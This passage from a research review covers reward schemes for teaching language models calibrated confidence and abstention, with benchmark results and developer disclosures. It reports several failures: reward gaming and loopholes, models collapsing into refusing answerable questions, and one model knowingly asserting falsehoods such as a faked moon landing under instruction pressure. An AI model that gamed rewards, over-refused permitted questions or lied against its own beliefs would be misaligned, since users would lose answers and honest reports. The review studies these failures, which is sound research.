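| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5 | 0.18 | 47.3 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, correctness only | 66.6 | 0.32 | 47.2 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0 | 0.16 | 51.0 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1 | 0.15 | 51.6 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, correctness only | 59.5 | 0.35 | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B, RLCR | 52.1 | 0.29 | 42.1 | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7 | 0.25 | 43.3 | 0.19 |

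RL-ARC had lower calibration error than RLCR in every comparison, and higher accuracy. It improved on RLCR much less than RLCR improved on rewarding correctness alone. In other domains, Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC was 0.54 with either method, so RL-ARC made the model's confidence less inflated but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-8B's AUROC was 0.66 with RLCR and 0.69 with RL-ARC.

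RL-ARC gives up the guarantee that honesty is optimal. If both penalty weights equal λ, the expected reward is highest at

c_a = p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

which is always below p (unless p is 0 or 1). At λ = 0.5, a model with an even chance of being right does best by stating 44%. That bias could help when a model moves to unfamiliar questions and would otherwise be overconfident, but it is not a reward for accurate confidence in the strict sense.

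But the tilt doesn't explain most of the gain. When Lee and Lee kept only the penalty on wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error in other domains was 0.15, compared with 0.20 for RLCR. With only the penalty on right answers, it was 0.21. Under the wrong-answer penalty alone, the best strategy is to always state zero confidence in the reasoning and p for the answer. The improvement must therefore come from how training proceeds, perhaps because a model tends to write similar numbers for both, so lowering one lowers the other.

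### Loss of accuracy

In theory, RLCR can reward honest confidence without reducing accuracy, but experimental results are mixed. Damani and colleagues found that accuracy fell by at most one point within the training domain. Lee and Lee found that it fell by about two points on Qwen2.5-7B and seven on a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found no loss on Qwen3-8B, where RLCR scored 65.3% on mathematics, compared with 64.2% for correctness-only training.

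*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) attributes the trade-off to conflicting gradients, meaning that the weight changes that would improve accuracy conflict with those that would improve calibration. This is compatible with RLCR's theorem, which describes the best final behaviour, not how training reaches it. The paper's method, DCPO, trains accuracy and calibration separately. In tests by Wang and colleagues, DCPO showed no clear advantage over RLCR, with accuracy of 64.7% against 65.3% on mathematics and ECE of 0.12 against 0.14.

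Some lost accuracy comes from mistakes in filling in the answer field. Damani and colleagues tried to improve RLCR's written analyses by first training the model on 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1. After mathematics training, this version had the best calibration, but its accuracy in other domains fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Instructing it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

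### Clustering on a few values

Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question from three open-weight models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was similarly high for wrong and right answers. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B still stated only a few different confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a harder test, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

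Reinforcement learning can reward a low confidence only if the model states one. For a model choosing among a fixed list of confidence values, Wang and colleagues show that the pressure on each value is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where πᵢ is the probability that the model states value i, uᵢ is the expected reward for stating it, and J is the average reward over all values. Take an answer with a 40% chance of being right. If the model states 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.4 in the other 1%, the pressure towards 0.4 is about 0.003. If it stated each number half the time, the pressure would be about 25 times larger. The more firmly a model has settled on a bad number, the more slowly training corrects it.

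*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports the same clustering on programming problems, where right and wrong answers received the same few confidence values even after RLCR or DCPO. Damani and colleagues, by contrast, found that their RLCR model used the whole range, with many values between 0.4 and 0.8, perhaps because they started with a model that had no post-training. Wang and colleagues started with one that had already learned to reason and to sound sure. RLCR's weaker result on Qwen3-8B in Damani and colleagues' own tests fits this explanation.

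Clustering limits the gains but doesn't eliminate them. Wang and colleagues write that RLCR failed to raise AUROC during training, but in their final results on mathematics, AUROC was 0.72 before any training and 0.82 after RLCR.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each response is the average of the question's success rate and that response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the right responses get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, so the average target still equals the success rate of 0.4. Because 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, the researchers select equal numbers of examples at each target value. The model learns to state low confidence from its wrong responses, but training on reasoning uses only the right ones.

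Adding this stage to RLCR cut ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 elsewhere. Without the reinforcement learning, CalibSFT worsened discrimination outside mathematics, lowering AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes a different fix, CREDO, which reads the confidence from the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs rather than from a number it writes. Training can then adjust those probabilities directly, including for confidence values the model would rarely have written.

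### Weak transfer to new domains

The averages for other domains obscure both overconfidence and underconfidence. After RLCR training on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model answered 12% of SimpleQA questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.34, and 91% of questions on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with an ECE of 0.30. If the model was consistently overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only about 15 points compared with 79 points for accuracy.

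The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because it was nearly always certain and nearly always right on that test. A model whose stated confidence is useless can therefore look well calibrated on a single benchmark.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidences were consistent with one another. They sampled several answers to each question, averaged the confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. The total should not exceed 1 when only one answer can be right. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar tests, so the model could be fairly sure of two answers that ruled each other out. They suggest longer training on more varied data.

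### Confidence and the written analysis

The analysis a model writes before stating its confidence may not identify the real problem with its answer, even though it reads like an explanation of that confidence. In one of Damani and colleagues' examples, five friends watch some films together and others in smaller groups, and the model has to count how many different films they watched. It answers 71 instead of 63 because it doesn't remove the films that the smaller groups shared. In its analysis, the model discusses a possible ambiguity in the wording but misses this mistake, and it states a confidence of 0.6.

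The analysis carries some information about whether an answer is right. Damani and colleagues removed the stated confidence and trained separate classifiers to predict correctness with and without the analysis. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better when they had the analysis. Those with 7 billion did equally well without it, presumably because a larger model can spot the weak points from the solution alone.

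Most of RLCR's calibration benefit comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the correctness-only model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. A developer could therefore train with the analysis and omit it in deployment, which would make replies shorter but calibration slightly worse.

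### Model size and the need for checkable answers

Damani, Tan, Lee and Wang and their colleagues experimented on models with at most about 8 billion parameters, far below frontier scale. A larger model may have better information about its own errors, which the reward could bring out. It may also be better at finding loopholes in the reward. Damani and colleagues expect larger models to be more prone to giving deliberately wrong answers when the reward covers only calibration.

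All these rewards also depend on a program that can mark each answer right or wrong. The model learns to predict whether the program will mark its answer right, so if the program wrongly rejects one right answer in ten, a model that is certain of its answers gets the highest average reward by stating 90% confidence. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers partly for this reason. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work. Many requests to an assistant, such as for a summary or a plan, have no single answer to check.

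## Training rewards for saying "I don't know"

RLCR trains a model to report how likely its answer is to be right, and a person or program then decides what to do with that number. A developer can instead train the model to make this decision by answering some questions and replying "I don't know" to others. This suits a chat assistant, because nobody has to compare a number with a threshold. But the user never sees the withheld answer, which they could still have used if it were marked as 40% likely to be right.

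### Supervised training on the model's own mistakes

The older method is supervised. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had a model answer every training question once, then trained it on the correct answers, followed by "I am sure" for questions it had got right and "I am unsure" for the rest. A variant trained the model to refuse the questions it had got wrong, and later papers mostly use that variant for comparison.

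These labels describe the model as it was before training. The model may have missed a question by chance in its one attempt, or may learn the answer from other training examples, but the label still trains it to decline. The model can also learn to decline too many questions. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an R-Tuned version of the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. It declined 88% of the questions, although the original model had answered 82% of them correctly.

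### The three-way reward and the abstention trap

Reinforcement learning avoids stale labels by grading the model's current answers. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues at a threshold of 0.5.

The training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to one question and compares them. Response i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

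Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If right answers earn 1 and everything else 0, an abstention never beats a wrong answer and always loses to a right one, and *TruthRL* reports that abstention quickly fell to nearly zero. Under the three-way reward, abstaining gains whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group.

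Suppose the model gives eight responses to a question, six of them wrong and two "I don't know". The average reward is −0.75, so an abstention is 0.75 above average and a wrong answer 0.25 below. Dividing by s (0.43) gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Training therefore reinforces abstention before the model has found a right answer, even if it could have found one with more attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt fails six times in a row about a quarter of the time. If the model comes to abstain every time, every response earns 0, every advantage is 0, and the model stops learning from that question.

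Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common of those that could teach the model when to abstain. With the smallest batches they tried, the model soon abstained on every question. Lowering the reward for abstaining does not help in groups with no correct answers. If abstaining earned −0.9 instead of 0, dividing by s would still give it an advantage of +1.73.

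### Rewards that adapt to the question

KARL, a method from Gao and colleagues, bases its reward on whether any response in a group of responses to the same question is right. If at least one is, right answers earn +1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. To keep the model from learning to abstain too often, the first stage of training uses a simpler reward for half the questions, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a group with no right answers has no effect. The second stage uses the adaptive reward for every question.

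| Training of Llama-3.1-8B, tested on Natural Questions | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Right when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 41 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 | 57 |
| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 56 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 75 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 72 |

KARL gives more right answers than the three-way reward but also more wrong ones, so it does better when the penalty for a wrong answer is small. With a one-point penalty, KARL scores 26 per 100 questions and the three-way reward scores 23. With a three-point penalty, KARL scores −7 and the three-way reward scores about 0.

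The reason is that its reward penalizes abstaining if even one other attempt in the group is right. Suppose the group contains seven other attempts at the question, each with probability p of being right. Abstaining then earns +1 with probability (1 − p)⁷ and −1 otherwise, so it beats answering only when (1 − p)⁷ > p, which means p is below about 20%. Under the three-way reward, abstaining beats answering whenever p is below 50%.

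The first stage needs a mix of both rewards. When Gao and colleagues used only the plain reward in that stage, the model stopped abstaining, and it never started again because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three-way reward and changes only the advantage of abstentions, to which it adds 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. If all the attempts are right, the advantage of abstaining falls by 1. In the group with six wrong answers, p̂ is 0 and the advantage rises by 1, so TIAR would strengthen the trap. Its real use is to discourage needless abstention on easy questions.

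TIAR's measured benefit is slight. Llama-3.1-8B abstained more appropriately with TIAR than with the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets, and its average accuracy was 72.6% with TIAR and 72.7% with the plain reward. Each figure comes from a single training run. Scaling the adjustment down to 0.3 hurt both abstention and accuracy, but scaling it to 0.5 hurt neither, so chance differences between runs may be larger than the effect.

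### The size of the abstention reward

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the reward fixed but tried several values for abstaining. If abstaining earns a reward r, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen3-4B: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
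|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, a blind guess among four options earned the same on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained. Granite's collapse is easy to explain, because before training, answering every question would have earned it about −0.06 per question, less than the 0 or 0.3 it could get by never answering. Answering every question would have earned Qwen 0.35 per question, more than any of the abstention rewards. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

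On open-ended mathematics, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it finished training without abstaining, because reinforcement learning had too few abstentions to reinforce. Supervised training beforehand fixed this, but labelling a random 30% of questions "I don't know" worked better than labelling the questions the model had missed, as R-Tuning does. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, the model trained on random labels was right on 35% of questions and wrong on 26%, against 21% and 34% with R-Tuning's labels. Jha and colleagues attribute R-Tuning's worse result to the number of refusals, because the model already declined about 60% of questions after the R-Tuning stage and did not recover.

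### Agreement and retrieved documents as rewards

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, had the model end each answer with "sure" or "unsure", and counted "unsure" as abstaining. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. "Sure" earned a reward if the answer's group contained at least five of the ten, and "unsure" earned one if it contained fewer. With this reward alone, the model learned to give many different wrong answers marked "unsure", so they added a reward for right answers.

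Each model's score measured whether it still answered the questions it had originally got right and abstained on those it had missed. On the type of question used in training, R-Tuning scored 79 out of 100 and the agreement reward 74. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test not used in training, the agreement reward scored 71 and R-Tuning 50. But agreement doesn't detect firmly learned mistakes, so the agreement reward can teach the model to call a wrong answer "sure".

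Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used web pages instead of an answer key to score replies. A second model compares the whole reply with the retrieved text and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds one. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer, and the reward alone would favour abstaining every time. A KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour, prevents this. When the researchers weakened the penalty, the model wrote short, uninformative replies.

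After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy when answering rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it abstained on 27.5%, and its accuracy when answering rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. The share of all questions it got right fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The reward needs no answer key, so it also works on long replies. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

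### Which answers the abstentions replaced

A good abstention replaces an answer that would have been wrong. The table shows how each model's results changed after training, in percentage points of all questions.

| Training, model and test | Abstained | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval reward, Qwen3-8B, PopQA | +46.8 | −44.4 | −2.4 |
| Retrieval reward, Qwen3-8B, GPQA | +26.3 | −21.7 | −4.6 |
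| KARL, Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | +34.6 | −38.6 | +4.0 |
| Three-way reward, same model and test | +47.6 | −43.8 | −3.8 |
| R-Tuning, same model and test | +50.8 | −36.9 | −13.9 |
| Abstention reward of 0.3, Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | +33.7 | −17.0 | −17.4 |

On MedMCQA, Qwen3-4B's new abstentions replaced as many right answers as wrong ones. That is still better than abstaining at random, since only 29% of its original answers were wrong. On PopQA, about 95% of Qwen3-8B's new abstentions replaced wrong answers. Random abstention would also have removed mostly errors, because 78% of the model's original answers were wrong.

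These net changes reflect both abstention and learning, because KARL's first stage also taught the model to answer more questions correctly. Chen and colleagues separated the two by telling the model to give its best guess. Its accuracy was then 20.6% on PopQA, up from 20.2% before training, and 48.8% on GPQA, up from 48.2%. Training had therefore changed when the model answered without reducing its knowledge.

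### Following a threshold in the prompt

A quiz player and a pharmacist want different amounts of caution from a model, but each method above trains it to use a fixed amount. Behaviourally calibrated training requires the model to follow a confidence threshold t stated in the prompt, as in the open-rubric tests of Kalai and colleagues.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) began by trying this directly in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They gave each training question a random threshold t and penalized wrong answers by t/(1 − t). The model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often at t = 0, where it should always answer. They had more success with the same reward as RLCR. With this approach, the model stated its confidence, and software then compared that with t.

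They trained this version, a 4-billion-parameter model, only on mathematics and then tested it on SimpleQA. Its ranking of answers by confidence carried over from mathematics much better than its level of confidence did. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before training, with AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.70. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it made the correct choice between answering and abstaining on 54% of questions, up from 14%. Abstaining on every question would have been correct 94% of the time, because the model could answer only 6% of them correctly.

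*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure of the direct method to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, a wrong answer loses 0.11 points at t = 0.1 and 9 points at t = 0.9. After the division, abstaining has the same advantage of 1.73 in both cases, so the model cannot learn that t matters. Most groups contain only one or two different rewards, so the division removes the effect of t from them too.

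Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. Abstaining then gains 0.08 at t = 0.1 and 6.75 at t = 0.9, so the strict thresholds would dominate training. To counter this, RLEC multiplies all rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. The break-even point stays at t, and by the end the gains are 0.075 and 0.675.

RLEC produced the first single model to follow such thresholds. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests, and its accuracy when answering rose from 68% to 81%, nine points short of the strictest target of 90%. At t = 0, it answered 57.4% of all test questions correctly, only slightly below the 58.2% for a model trained only on correctness.

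RLEC works best in mathematics. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, accuracy fell short of the threshold by 38 points on average, even though the thresholds averaged only 45%. He et al. suggest that there is less room to control accuracy this way when a model lacks the facts. But a model that knows 5% of the answers has a strong reason to abstain, so the shortfall looks like a failure to recognise ignorance.

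Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, argue against training models to choose between answering and abstaining. If a model answers with probability a, the reward's push on that probability is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is one half and about 0.001 when a is one in a thousand. The KL penalty's pull back towards the original model shrinks by the same factor, so once a model has nearly stopped answering, almost nothing moves it to start again. Its average reward rises from below zero towards zero as it stops answering, so the training curve looks like progress. In their experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve.

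The proposed remedy is to train stated confidence and apply the threshold only in deployment. A stated confidence always receives a score, so the training signal doesn't vanish. The proofs assume simplified models and that answering every question loses points on average, as it did for Granite. RLEC did not collapse, perhaps because its training included many thresholds low enough that answering gains points on average. At 30 billion parameters, RLEC and an RLCR model with an external threshold made about the same number of errors at the same coverage. RLEC could reach lower coverage and responded to threshold changes as small as 0.01, while the RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of 0.1.

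### Questions without an answer

These methods teach abstention mostly through questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. Users also ask questions that have no answer or that leave out a necessary detail. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that include unsolved problems, underspecified requests, false premises, subjective questions and outdated information. Across 20 models, size made little difference to abstention. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

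Pan and colleagues ran AbstentionBench on their Llama model after TIAR training on 656 factual questions. The model abstained on every question in a set with unknown answers, on 64% of mathematics problems with missing information and on 47% of questions with a false premise. Training with the three-way reward gave nearly the same rates. The comparison does not include the untrained model, so neither result shows how much the training contributed.

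The same Llama model had mixed results against three much larger models on a smaller sample. On questions about outdated information, it abstained in 71% of the cases where it should have, compared with 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for GPT-5.2 and 20% for Gemini 3. On questions with false premises, it abstained in 52% of such cases, compared with 56% to 67% for the other three. A small language model graded the responses and agreed with human judges 82% of the time.

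*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models fail to abstain even when their internal states indicate that a problem has no solution. Rewarding abstention might correct this if the training questions included unanswerable ones.

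## What developers disclose, and how their released models behave

Researchers tested the training rewards described in the last two sections on small models that anyone can inspect. For the most widely used models, public information comes mainly from developers' own documents and outsiders' measurements after release. Developers of closed models often state an aim (such as that the model should admit what it doesn't know) and report some effects (such as how often the finished model is wrong), but don't describe the training method that connects the two.

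### Stated aims and described methods

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. RLCR's reward produces the same order. If "confident" means 90% stated confidence and "hedged" means 60%, the five outcomes earn 0.99, 0.84, 0, −0.36 and −0.81.

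But the Model Spec only ranks the outcomes, without saying how much worse one is than another. If a right answer earns one point and no answer earns zero, a wrong answer could lose a tenth of a point or nine points without changing the ranking. The model should answer only when it is at least about 9% confident in the first case, and 90% in the second. The Model Spec therefore leaves open how cautious the model should be, and it gives no method for achieving its aim.

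OpenAI's system cards add little about method. The training sections of *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) use the same wording to explain that reinforcement learning teaches OpenAI's models to reason before answering, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Neither section mentions a reward for accurate confidence or for abstaining. Ordinary rewards for correctness already favour catching mistakes, so the wording doesn't imply any training for calibration, although a model that recognises its mistakes might also become better calibrated. OpenAI was more specific in GPT-5's card, where it described rewarding the model for admitting that it could not finish a task.

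In its constitution, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has one sentence on post-training, which again gives the aim, an assistant whose behaviour matches the constitution, but not the method. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the earlier Fable 5, lists training data and methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose. Anthropic does publish many measurements of how its finished models behave.

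Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists hallucination as a known limitation. That entry doesn't explain how Google trains the model to avoid hallucinating.

Open-weight developers have sometimes described their methods in detail. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 has an early example, which Meta summed up as teaching the model to "know what it knows":

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data and have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
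2. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3, without the passage.
3. Have Llama 3 grade the answers, using the passage as the reference, for correctness and for how informative they are.
4. Where the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal, and train on that.

This resembles R-Tuning, but with several attempts at each question instead of one. Meta did not report how much this step alone changed the model's behaviour.

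Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, describes two training rewards that could conflict. One comes from a judge model that checks for factual claims unsupported by the material at hand. The other comes from Kimi K2 itself, which compares replies using a list of rules, some of which penalise hedges such as "I might be wrong". Moonshot acknowledged that the rules may favour confident-sounding replies even when a question is ambiguous. A closed developer could train with a similar rule, which outsiders would have to infer from the model's behaviour.

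### AA-Omniscience: knowledge and guessing in one score

The company Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, runs the most detailed public comparison of this behaviour. Declan Jackson, William Keating and colleagues introduced the test it uses in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). An automated agent writes factual questions from reliable texts, and people review the questions. The original set had 6,000 questions in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer from memory, without web search.

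Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines two measures besides accuracy. The net score follows the same rule as Anthropic's: the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. The hallucination rate looks only at the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are wrong. A model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never declined. A model that gets 10 right and 9 wrong and declines the other 81 has a rate of 10%, although nearly half of its answers are wrong. The rate describes what a model does when it lacks the right answer, and it has to be read together with accuracy. If a is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate,

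net score = a − h(1 − a)

Any two of the three figures therefore give the third.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, but the hallucination rate usually quoted for it is 86%. If that is right, GPT-5.5 answered 37 questions in 100 wrongly and declined or partly answered only 6, for a net score of 20.

Other published scores allow a rough check of the 86% figure. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest net score, 33, until June. GPT-5.5 can't have scored more than that, so it must have been wrong on at least 24 questions in 100, a hallucination rate of at least about 56%. This is enough to show that the most accurate model of the time usually gave a wrong answer when it did not have the right one, but not to confirm the 86% figure.

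### A year of results

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Anthropic led because its models hallucinated less, while OpenAI and xAI did well mainly because theirs were accurate. xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate. Artificial Analysis thought this might be due to its size, reportedly 3 trillion parameters.

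By June 2026 Anthropic led for the opposite reason. Claude Fable 5 set a record net score of 40, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed to accuracy rather than to few hallucinations. *Behold Mythos!* reports that it ranked first for accuracy and 15th for avoiding hallucination. The Decoder put its hallucination rate at 55%. That rate and the net score imply about 61 right answers, 21 wrong ones and 17 abstentions or partial answers per 100 questions.

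Claude Opus 5 moved in the same direction. The Decoder reported that its net score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but that its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. For any net score between 20 and 40, those changes imply roughly ten more right answers and three more wrong ones per 100 questions. Opus 5 is the better model if each error subtracts one point, but Opus 4.8 is probably better if each error subtracts four or more.

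Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead by early November, shortly before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The table compares Gemini with Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy. Artificial Analysis published the net scores, Fable 5.1's accuracy and Gemini's hallucination rate. The other figures are calculated from these using the formula.

| Per 100 questions, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
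|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Declined or partly right | 37 | 10 |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Right answers as a share of right and wrong | 93% | 76% |

Fable 5.1 gives 9 more right answers than Gemini and 17 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. With a penalty of three points, which matches a confidence threshold of 75%, Gemini would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

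The table doesn't show whether Gemini's lower accuracy comes from having less knowledge or from more often withholding answers it would have got right. Chen and colleagues told their own model to make its best guess on every question, and doing the same with Gemini would separate the two explanations. If its accuracy rose to 68%, the models would have similar knowledge but differ in how often they withhold correct answers.

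A low hallucination rate alone is not evidence that an assistant is reliable. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in early November, at 4%, but was outside the top three on net score. It therefore cannot have scored more than 46, so it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. A model of that size can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all the rest.

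GPT-6 Astra led on net score in September with 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 43, so extra reasoning did not help it recall facts or recognise when it didn't know them. These scores predate version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new set, so the year's rise from near zero to 54 is probably not due to easier questions.

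AA-Omniscience is also relevant to the argument that leaderboards reward guessing, because it is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' headline Intelligence Index, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A developer that wants to rank high on the index now has some reason to reduce wrong answers, although a model can still gain by guessing when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The benchmark table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, covers coding, science, robotics and office work but omits AA-Omniscience.

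### Factual tests in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic also runs its own factual tests and reports net scores. It tested Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model of April 2026, on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions written by people. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, reports that the model was right on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%. The remaining 27% must be wrong answers, which gives a net score of 33 on the hundred-point scale. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was right on 41%. Like Fable 5, Mythos Preview knew more but also guessed a good deal. Its hallucination rate on this test would be 68% by Artificial Analysis' definition.

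In September, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the public part of AA-Omniscience. Its net score was 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale. Mythos 5 scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the error bars, and every other Claude model scored lower. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

Since the net score barely moved, the two increases must have been nearly equal. If the models' knowledge was otherwise the same, the extra answers were right about half the time. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining score equally well under a one-point penalty for wrong answers. The change would lower the score under a larger penalty but raise plain accuracy. Anthropic doesn't say whether it intended the change.

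The score is much higher than the 43 that Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 in the same month, although the two models have identical weights. The choice of questions probably explains little of the gap. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between the public and private questions of version 1.1. Fable's fallback to a weaker model explains some of the gap. Fable 5 fell back on 9% of the questions, so even if the fallback model's net score on those were 40 points lower, the total would fall by less than 4 points. Prompts, grading or reasoning settings presumably explain much of the rest.

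A model can also give a false answer despite having the correct information. MASK, another test in the card, elicits the model's belief and then pressures the model to contradict it, through the user or the developer's instructions. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When the instructions called for it, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, it identified these claims as false and treated the request as "low-harm". Better calibration wouldn't prevent such answers, because the model's estimate of the truth was already right.

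### Guessed figures and overstated novelty in scientific work

Unlike factual questions, research plans have no answer key, so evidence about a model's confidence in scientific work comes mostly from experts who read what it produces. Anthropic recruits such experts to test whether its models reach the company's biological and chemical capability thresholds, and they wrote a good deal about overconfidence in their reports on Mythos 5.1.

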